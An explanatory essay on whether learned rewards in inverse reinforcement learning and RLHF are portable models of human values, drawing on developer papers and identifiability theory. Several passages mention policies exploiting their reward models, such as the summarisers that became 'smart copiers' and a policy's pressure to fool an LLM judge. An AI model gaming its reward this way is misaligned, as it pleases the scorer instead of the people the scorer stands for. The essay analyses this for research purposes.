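# Learned reward as a portable model of values or a disposable training signal

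## The two ideas of what a learned reward is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. In textbook problems, a programmer writes this rule by hand, such as one point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule, so since the late 1990s researchers have tried to learn it from people, either from their behavior or from their choices between options.

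That effort led to two bodies of work. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the product is the learned reward, a short statement of what somebody wants that a researcher could read, keep, and give to another machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chat assistants, the reward is a tool for producing the tuned model. People describe the rewards from both as models of human values. Whether a learned reward fits that description or is better thought of as a signal for one round of training depends on what such rewards can do.

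### Reward, policy and environment

When someone drives to work, the environment is the road network, the traffic and the physics of the car. The state at each moment includes the car's position and speed and where the other cars are. The driver takes an action, such as braking or changing lane, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function gives a number to states or actions, such as a large positive number for arriving, a very large negative one for a collision, and perhaps a small bonus for driving in the middle lane.

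The formal name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process. Besides states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, it has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π is the total it can expect to collect:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Once the reward and the transition probabilities are fixed, the best policy can be computed, but the reward is hard to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a dislike of changing lanes too often, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could write down those weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers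 adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

### Why the reward and not the policy

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of working out what reward an agent is pursuing by watching it act. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued for learning the reward function because it, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

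A reward can remain useful where a policy fails because it specifies what to aim for, rather than what to do in one particular environment. Suppose a policy for driving to work is to turn left at the third light, turn right at the bakery, and keep to the inside lane on the bridge. If the council closes the bridge, that policy is no help in finding another route, but the reward (arrive soon, hit nothing, obey the signs) still ranks every possible detour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy unusable, with no simple way to revise it. The reward still applies after such a change. If the new environment has extra states, somebody has to extend the reward to cover them, but the policy may have to be discarded entirely.

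Calling a learned reward "transferable" leaves out that whoever receives it in a new setting must run reinforcement learning or planning again to get behaviour from it. The reward is therefore transferable only to someone with the means to do this.

Abbeel and Ng described the sentence as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, not as a finding, and concluded from it only that learning the reward "seems natural". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) later showed that the presupposition has exceptions. For each of three ways of defining a task, there are tasks in some environments that no standard reward function captures. For example, suppose the owner of a private road lets cars keep left or keep right the whole way, but not switch sides, and the state records only which stretch of road the car is on. A reward that makes both all-left and all-right optimal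 has to make left and right equally good on every stretch, which makes switching sides optimal too. The problem goes away if the state also records which side the car has been using. A reward therefore defines a task only together with a detailed enough description of the world.

### How inverse reinforcement learning gets a reward

In the basic IRL problem, everything in the decision process is known except the reward. Given either an expert's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), the aim is to find a reward that best explains the behaviour. Ng and Russell showed that, when the whole policy is known, a reward qualifies if and only if the expert's action in every state leads on average to at least as much future reward as any other action would.

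Many rewards pass that test (a reward of zero everywhere passes it for any driver), so Ng and Russell added two preferences. They looked for a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards in a way that pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero. The rewards they recovered were therefore "succinct" partly because the algorithm was designed to favour short ones.

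For larger problems, researchers usually describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s). Learning the reward then means learning the weights w. Arora and Doshi give helicopter flight as the application that drew attention to the field. Researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used that reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The example shows the appeal of IRL, which here transferred a person's preferences to a machine as a couple of dozen numbers.

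Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm, though, already used the learned reward differently. It starts with an arbitrary policy and records how much of each feature that policy accumulates on average over time. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to be optimal for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights puts the expert more than a small amount ε ahead of every policy in the collection. Because a policy's value is the weights multiplied by its accumulated features, for any true weights of bounded size, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the expert.

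That guarantee doesn't require the weights found along the way to be the expert's, and Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets their "reward function" as a classifier. Each round produces a rule for telling the expert from the learner's attempts so far, and the learner then searches for a policy that passes as the expert. On that reading, each reward is only a means of finding the next policy. The guarantee also applies only to the roads on which the expert drove, since the accumulated features depend on the environment as well as on the driver. The idea of a disposable reward therefore predates the language-model era. It was already present in Abbeel and Ng's paper, which appeared four years after Ng and Russell's sentence and repeated it approvingly.

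### RLHF step by step

Text generation can be described the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats it as a decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment only appends that token to the text. The reward is missing because no external source scores a summary or a piece of advice. RLHF learns a reward from comparisons, whereas IRL would infer one from demonstrations.

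*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the early versions of the method for language, developed at OpenAI, and its steps are still the clearest introduction to the method.

1. *Sample answers.* The starting model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, wrote four continuations for each prompt.
2. *Collect preferences.* Paid labellers picked the best of the four. (A common variant shows two answers and records which one the labeller preferred: a preference pair.) The team had first tried asking for absolute scores, and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently.
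3. *Fit a reward model.* The team took the starting language model, put a fresh final layer on it that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected ones.
4. *Optimise the policy.* Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write answers that score well, less a penalty for drifting away from where it started.

With ρ for the starting model, π for the model in training, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the quantity that training maximises is

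R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second grows as the new model makes an answer more likely than the old model did. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely has about 0.3 subtracted from its score, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

One reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty is that it stops the policy "from moving too far from the range where r is valid". The reward model was trained only on answers that one particular language model tends to write, and its scores for other kinds of answers are unreliable. In their summarisation runs, they collected fresh comparisons as the policy changed and rebuilt the reward model 19 times before training ended. Training on a learned reward worked for style tasks, where labellers preferred the model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one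 86% of the time.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Every answer still comes from the unmodified model, but a larger N makes it more likely that the top answer is one the reward model scored too highly. Best-of-N also needs the reward model for every prompt, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning runs without it.

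### From choices to scores

Step 3 needs a rule linking scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)) )

When two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that the judge will prefer each one 50% of the time. If they score 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. Ziegler and colleagues used the version for four options, in which an answer that scores one point above three equally scored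 alternatives should be chosen about 48% of the time.

Adding 10 to both summaries' scores makes them 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies, and a score of 12 means nothing by itself. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. The data therefore give no ground for saying that a summary scoring 3 is better than a poem scoring 2. Ziegler and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting and scaling the reward model so that answers from the starting model, GPT-2, averaged 0.

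The same exponential rule turns up in IRL. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of the time, assumes that an expert is more likely to choose actions with higher reward but does not always do so. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the probability of a course of action rises with the exponential of its total reward. The two methods are so similar that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) treats them as a single problem, reward learning, with different data. It also justifies the whole family in the old way, by describing the reward as "a succinct and transferable representation of the preferences of an agent". That claim was earlier made about weights on a handful of features, and it is now applied to neural networks fitted to labellers'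 choices.

### Four properties under one name

"Model of values" can mean that a learned reward is compact, portable, inspectable or faithful to what people want. A reward can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a driving reward based only on speed takes one line to write, works on any road and is easy to inspect, but it isn't faithful because it also rewards running red lights. A list that awards a point for each correct turn on one commute is just as easy to inspect but useless in the next town. A large network might score a drive exactly as a careful examiner would on the roads in its training data, but be hard to inspect and fail on other roads.

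Compactness is the easiest to check, because it can be counted. The helicopter reward had 24 features, though a fair count would include the work that went into choosing them. The reward model of Ziegler and colleagues was the language model with a new last layer, so the "definition of the task" was about as large as the policy it was used to train. A short reward can also be dangerous. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent is indifferent to any feature the designer forgot to include in its reward, and that the list of things not to do is much longer than the list of things to do.

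The direct way to test whether a learned reward is portable is to freeze it, train a new policy on it from scratch, perhaps in a changed environment, and judge that policy by the true objective. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is not a substitute, because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce quite different behaviour if they disagree in a few places. They favour measuring how much less true reward the resulting policy gets than the expert. That requires knowing the true reward, which in practice means using a simulator or a game. Theory can't replace the test, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no guarantee of transfer even to an environment only slightly different from the original.

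"Portable" means something slightly different for language models. Ng and Russell's argument was about environments that change, but in text generation the environment always does the same thing, which is to append the next token. The prompts people send and the model writing the answers change instead. A language reward is portable if it still picks out good answers when they come from a model it has never scored.

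A learned reward is inspectable if a person can read how it weighs different outcomes. Someone who can see that it penalises a collision a hundred times as heavily as a late arrival can predict what it will favour in an untried case, and can object beforehand. Correct predictions of this kind would be evidence of inspectability. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters has no readable list of penalties, so researchers have to test how it scores different inputs or look for structure inside it.

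Faithfulness is the hardest to establish because the obvious test is circular. If the labellers whose judgements trained the model like its answers, that shows only that training has fitted those labellers. Ziegler and colleagues called evaluation by the same pool of people "perilous". Their summarisers for news and forum posts became "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. When the researchers did the four-way forum-post comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model that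 perfectly reproduced those labellers' choices would also have reproduced any habit of favouring copied text.

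## What developers do with reward models after training

Ziegler and colleagues rebuilt their summarisation reward model 19 times while training a single policy. But that was a research project with a small language model, and a company that ships an assistant might have reason to look after its reward model more carefully. The best evidence comes from developers' own papers, which usually explain how a team trained and used its reward model but rarely report what happened to it after the product's release.

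### One reward model for three sizes of policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same reward model of 6 billion parameters. It chose the smaller reward model mostly because those with 175 billion parameters trained less stably and needed far more computing power, while smaller ones led to equally strong policies in early experiments. Sharing one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

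Developers trained several policies of different sizes with one reward model, but the policies were otherwise similar. Each began as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the same kind of demonstrations. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model ranked answers from supervised models of that sort, so the answers it had to score were of a familiar kind.

The team also used the reward model in place of labellers when asking people would have been slow. They chose which supervised model to keep by its reward score, because the scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of fit did. They picked the best versions of two baselines, GPT-3 models tuned on public collections of language tasks, in the same way. Two of the researchers competed to find text that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a prompt. Each spent an hour searching, and the prefix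 with the highest reward score won. Finally, the team used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a network that reinforcement learning uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

### Replaced every week

A month later, Anthropic reported a much shorter cycle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their policies and their reward models, which they called preference models, about once a week. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and then new policies on the combined data.

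Bai and colleagues did this because a preference model became less reliable as answers got better. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. For roughly the first 150,000 training samples, both models gave the policy similar scores. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other model did. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, and the improved policy could now supply such answers.

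The new data helped. In a controlled experiment, one policy was trained with about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another with the same number drawn evenly from early, intermediate and weekly-updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the newer answers were harder to judge, even for the final preference model, which agreed with people on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models but only 67% of those from the weekly-updated ones.

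Anthropic trained a new preference model each week on all the comparisons its crowdworkers had made so far, so the comparisons stayed in use longer than any one model.

Meta followed a similar routine for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team collected human comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models. It produced five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, the team generated several answers to every prompt with the current chat model, used the best reward model available to select one, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. This method, called rejection sampling, is essentially best-of-N sampling followed by training. For the last version, the team added reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT.

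Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims conflicted, and combined their scores with a rule. The rule used the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Developers could therefore change what the assistant valued by moving a threshold, without retraining either reward model.

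Up to V3, the team trained each version only on samples from the previous version, and V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data, which largely fixed the problem. Only the largest model (70 billion parameters) generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models were trained on the answers the reward model scored highest, so they learned its choices from ordinary training text.

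### Measuring models and filtering data

Meta also used its reward models to evaluate Llama 2 during development. To choose among variants in each round, the team looked first at scores from its latest reward models, and it saved human evaluation for major versions. The team knew that grading a model with the signal that had trained it was risky, so it trained a second, more general reward model on public data and found no disagreement between the two. However, Llama 2's margin over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's own reward models were, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

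With Llama 3, filtering training data became a large part of the reward model's use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model that selected the best of several candidate answers and also graded training examples, counting those with scores in the top quarter as high quality. A second grader, a Llama 3 model prompted to do so, rated each example for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two graders often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either grader rated it as high quality, because this combination caught the most good examples in an internal test. Meta was treating the reward model as a fallible measure of quality that could miss good examples another grader might catch.

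For mathematics, Meta trained additional reward models to detect mistakes in the intermediate steps of a solution. It used them to filter faulty reasoning out of the training data and, for harder problems, to guide a search through possible steps.

Alibaba's Qwen team used reward models even earlier, to help filter synthetic text for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from trillions of words before it is tuned as an assistant. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names two of these reward models. One was a private general-purpose model. The other, Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, was a mathematics model from the previous generation, Qwen2, and so helped choose training text for its successor.

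Filtering data with a reward model complicates the idea that learned reward is a disposable training signal, because the reward model's influence can last long after a team deletes it. Every model the team later trains on the filtered data will still reflect what the reward model let through. Those preferences are hard to infer from the dataset, and the team can't correct them without filtering again.

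### Rewards without a reward model

Developers can also do without a trained reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs to adjust the language model directly, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The Qwen team used it for mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic, where right answers often exist but are hard to identify with a reward model. The team checked answers by running code or comparing them with a reference, then built about 150,000 pairs with passing answers as preferred and failing ones as rejected. It used the reward model in the later stage to train for qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness.

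By 2026 a developer could rely even less on learned reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's full recipe for turning GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public language model with 106 billion parameters, into an assistant. Amazon began with a round of supervised fine-tuning, then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, and only the last stage used a reward model trained on preferences.

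| Stage, in order | Where the reward came from |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Automatic checkers |
| Coding | Automatic checkers |
| Instruction following | A language model grading against a rubric |
| General tool use | Rule-based checks |
| Software tasks | Running tests on the code |
| Web search | A language model as judge |
| Open-ended answers (RLHF) | A published reward model |

Chang and colleagues trained first on the rewards that are hardest to cheat and last on the preference reward, so that the policy would spend as little time as possible under pressure to exploit the preference reward. They put instruction following early, even though a language model judged it, because the policy could already do most of what that stage required and had little to gain from fooling the judge.

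A unit test has much of what Ng and Russell wanted from a reward. It is short, a programmer can read it, and it gives the same result whichever model wrote the code. But a programmer or a language model writes the test directly rather than inferring it from human behaviour, and it covers only what its author thought to check. Developers still use preference-trained reward models for qualities nobody can write a test for, such as whether a reply is tactful or too long, and these are also where it is hardest to tell whether the reward is right.

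### Rufus-Air and a reward model off the shelf

For its last stage, Amazon's team used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, rather than training one or collecting new human labels. As its name indicates, the reward model derives from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while the policy came from the GLM family. This was a harder transfer than OpenAI's in 2022 because the reward model had to score a policy from another developer's line of models.

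The team considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, and the choice depended on what the reward model could score reliably. HelpSteer3 had more varied and complex tasks, but training on its prompts raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts about following detailed instructions or using tools were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met all the constraints. The team chose HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project. Training on the full set damaged coding and instruction following, so the team first removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which left 75,815 prompts.

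Four years later, another company used Anthropic's prompts for training, but not the answers or the crowdworkers' choices between them. It used those choices to compare the datasets beforehand, and the Skywork model then supplied every score.

Chang and colleagues added a linear length penalty to the Skywork score because answers had been growing longer through the earlier stages without becoming more useful. The penalty lowered the scores of over-long answers, but only when the raw score was positive.

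Amazon's length penalty applies only to answers that score above zero, but comparisons can't determine where zero lies on a reward model's scale. This is normally harmless with the training method Amazon used, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It matters here because the penalty depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every Skywork score would fit human choices equally well, yet it would expose many more long answers to the penalty. The preferred answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23 on the published scale, and an answer with that score would escape the penalty at any length. Amazon's policy may well have written answers that scored higher. Still, a reward that only ranks answers can cause trouble for a new user who treats its scores as absolute amounts.

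The stage improved Rufus-Air's results on Arena-Hard v2, the measure the team chose. In this benchmark, a language model, here Claude Sonnet 4, compares each answer to a difficult open-ended prompt with one from an older GPT-4. Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. None of the other benchmarks the team monitored during the run moved by more than 1.3 points. On creative writing, the model still trailed GLM-4.5-Air, the version tuned by the base model's own developer, which scored 60.3%.

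This is good evidence that a published reward model can be useful to developers who didn't train it, but weaker evidence that the model carries human values from one policy to another. A language model did the final judging, and Chang and colleagues report no human evaluation of the stage. The policy had also been through seven earlier stages, so the reward model was refining an already capable assistant, whereas a full retraining test would start from scratch. There was no matching run without the length penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Skywork's preferences and how much from Amazon's correction to them.

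### Replaced, retired, private or reused

Calling a reward model disposable could mean that a newer one has replaced it, that its owner no longer uses it, that its owner keeps it private, or that nobody else would want it. The published evidence for these claims varies greatly in strength.

In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and Meta both described replacing reward models as routine. Each new model learned from a growing set of comparisons, which makes it more like a new edition than a fresh start. If the comparisons are the lasting record of what people wanted, the reward model is a summary of them that a team can rebuild when it needs a better one.

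None of these developers reports retiring a reward model altogether. A developer that replaces a model in one job may still keep it for another, such as filtering data or checking whether its successor has drifted. The developers don't report how often they do this.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders lacked full access to the data, models and training details behind both Claude and Llama 2. When a company withholds a reward model, outsiders can't tell whether it does so because the model is worthless outside one training run or because it is valuable and a competitor would want it.

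Reuse by others is the clearest sign that a reward model has value beyond its first policy. Rufus-Air is a well-documented example, though it doesn't show how common the practice is. Developers who want to follow Amazon's example will find published rankings a poor guide to choosing a reward model. When the Qwen team compared its own reward model with three from other developers, the order depended on the test. Athene-RM-70B came last of the four on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, but first on RMB, another benchmark. The Qwen team also found that a higher benchmark score did not reliably mean a better policy after training. Amazon's trial runs with different prompts added substantial work for a team that had hoped to use a ready-made reward model, but these findings suggest they were a sensible precaution.

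All of this evidence comes from developers who chose to publish. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even the choice of reward model for rejection sampling is "not well documented in the literature". Chang and colleagues similarly say that reports on the tuning of recent models leave out the details another team would need. Their own recipe is one company's account of one model, and they don't claim that its order of stages is the best. There is no comparable public account of which reward models the leading laboratories of 2025 and 2026 keep, how long they keep them, or whether they reuse them for the next generation of assistants.

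## What theory says can be recovered from behaviour or comparisons

A reward model may not have learned what its labellers wanted, even if another team can reuse it, as Amazon did, because many different rewards fit the same choices. Some of these rewards would lead a new agent to the same behaviour in any setting, while others would do so only in the setting where the data came from. Researchers have worked out which rewards can be told apart using each kind of data. They usually assume unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove the ambiguity they find.

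### Rescaling and shaping

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. The extreme case is the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant is a milder case, since it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then, for each step from a state s to a state s', replace the reward r with

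r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run these terms cancel, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

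The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved this result. It also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than rescaling or potential-based shaping may alter the best policy. Programmers sometimes add shaping deliberately because well-chosen extra rewards can speed up training. Shaping is a problem in IRL because a learner that sees only good behaviour can't tell the true reward from a shaped one.

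### A shaped reward on a changed road

Suppose a driver at S can turn left to L, where the road continues to a goal, or right to R, a dead end. The true reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, the most the driver can collect is 1 from L, 0.9 from S (the goal is one step further away) and 0 from R. These totals are the value function, and a learner may end up with a reward that uses them as the potential.

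| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, left (to L) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| S, right (to R) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| L, onward (to the goal) | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, turning left earns 0 and turning right earns −0.9, so the driver correctly turns left. Each number is the action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available in that state. But entering the goal now also earns 0, so the reward doesn't identify the goal as the place to reach.

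If the roads are then swapped, so that left leads to R and right leads to L, the driver should turn right, which is worth 0.9 under the true reward. But if the learner stored the shaped reward by state and action, a new agent trained on it still gets 0 for left and −0.9 for right, so it turns left into the dead end.

The agent fails because the reward is attached to the action rather than to where it leads. Had the learner recorded 0 for going from S to L and −0.9 for going from S to R, the agent would have followed L to its new position. Shaping is therefore safe in a new environment if someone recomputes it from the state the agent actually enters. A network whose only inputs are the state and the action can't do that, because its rewards reflect where each action led in the old environment.

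### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed removing the ambiguity by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. They called a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition rules ("dynamics") being considered. They stated two theorems, both for maximum causal entropy reinforcement learning with a true reward that depends only on the state.

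1. Suppose the environment is "decomposable", and IRL finds a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy there. Then that reward is disentangled for all dynamics. In fact it equals the true reward plus a constant.
2. If a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics, it must depend only on the state.

Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

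The driving example shows why the first theorem needs such a condition. L and R are linked because the driver at S can reach either. A learner that can reward only places has to account for the left turn by making L, or what lies beyond it, worth more than R, and that explanation still holds after the swap. But L and the goal are not linked, because the driver always visits one after the other and never chooses between them. A learner could therefore put all the reward on L and none on the goal. If the council later built a road from S straight to the goal, an agent trained on that reward would still drive to L.

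Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that decomposability is not enough to recover the true reward up to a constant. Their counterexample has three states. From the middle state, an agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and in either outer state it stays forever. All three states are linked, yet the learned reward can differ from the true one by more than a constant. For discount factors close to 1, they proposed instead that P − I must have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. They acknowledged that nobody can check this condition when the dynamics are unknown, but expected real environments to be irregular enough to satisfy it.

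In a simpler case, both conditions are met but the reward still can't be recovered. Take two states in which every action leads to either state with equal probability. The states are linked, and P − I has the required rank of one. But the agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so its preference between the states can't be inferred from its behaviour, and any state-only reward fits. This happens because the transitions are random. When every action has a certain outcome, two states are linked only through states where the agent can choose between successors, and the proof by Fu and colleagues holds.

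The second theorem is also too broad as written, because it covers rewards that depend on the next state. A shaping term recomputed from the next state is not state-only, yet it preserves the best policy under any dynamics. The proof uses a reward attached to actions, similar to the one in the driving example, and the conclusion holds for rewards of that kind.

Fu and colleagues put the idea into practice with an algorithm called AIRL. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from two networks:

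f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The second network, h, is meant to absorb the shaping, so that a user can discard it and keep g. If transitions are deterministic, the environment is decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g is provably the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value function plus a constant. Without the split into g and h, the classifier's score at the optimum is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's own policy, so the learned reward only restates that policy.

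Restricting the reward to states is a disadvantage when people care about how something gets done as well as the outcome. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot in an unchanged environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only one. The loss was much smaller on the three other benchmark tasks. The training algorithm also affects which reward is recovered. Zhang and colleagues showed that if the expert only maximises reward but AIRL trains its policy with a bonus for varied behaviour, the recovered reward contains a term that depends on the policy, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment, even when the reward is nominally state-only.

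### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data from each of a range of sources. This ambiguity consists of the changes to the reward that would leave the data exactly the same. "Noisy" comparisons here follow the Bradley-Terry rule, in which a judge errs more often when two options are close in value.

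| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal policy, with all its equally good actions | Everything except which actions are best |
| The policy of an expert who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones | Shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps no episode can reach |
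| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments all but the order of rewards and which are zero |

In the last two rows, a judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because a perfect judge picks the better option every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. If a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry rule picks the better option 73% of the time, the gap between the two options' rewards is 1. The order of the options alone isn't enough to predict choices when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that a driver prefers a short trip to a medium one and a medium one to a long one, we can't say whether the driver would take the medium trip over an even chance of the short or the long one.

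The second row seriously limits portability. Suppose a road is clear half the time and jammed half the time, and the true reward is 0 either way. A reward of +10 for clear and −10 for jammed also averages 0, so it explains the driver's behaviour equally well. If the road becomes clear 60% of the time, the average under the second reward rises to 2. With +1,000 and −1,000 it rises to 200, and with the signs reversed it falls to −200. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the new odds differ from the old ones, any average value for the action can be produced by some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly.

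That proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to divide among the outcomes, so this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues warn that restricting rewards to this form assumes the true reward has it, which may be wrong. The theorem shows that the data can't guarantee successful transfer, not that transfer will fail. The result depends on which of the rewards that fit the data the learning algorithm selects. Demonstrations from several environments would narrow the choice. For example, observing the driver both before and after the roads were swapped could rule out the reward that always favours left.

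The transfer theorem applies to demonstrations but not to noisy comparisons, which reveal how much reward goes with each outcome. Comparisons of whole episodes still leave shaping undetermined, but only in a form that is harmless once someone recomputes it from the next state. In principle, the kind of data used in RLHF therefore supports a portable reward better than the demonstrations that IRL started from. This advantage depends on having unlimited comparisons and on judges who make more mistakes when two options are close in reward, as the formula assumes. Mistakes that a labeller makes through haste will distort the estimated gap between the options.

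### Direct preference optimisation and its implicit reward

For language models, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that rewards differing only by such constants lead to the same best policy when training penalises drift from a starting model. The missing constant therefore does no harm in ordinary RLHF, but it can matter when someone sets a threshold, as Amazon did with its length penalty.

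Doubling the reward does not change the optimal policy in plain reinforcement learning, but it makes the policy move further from its starting point when training includes a drift penalty of fixed strength.

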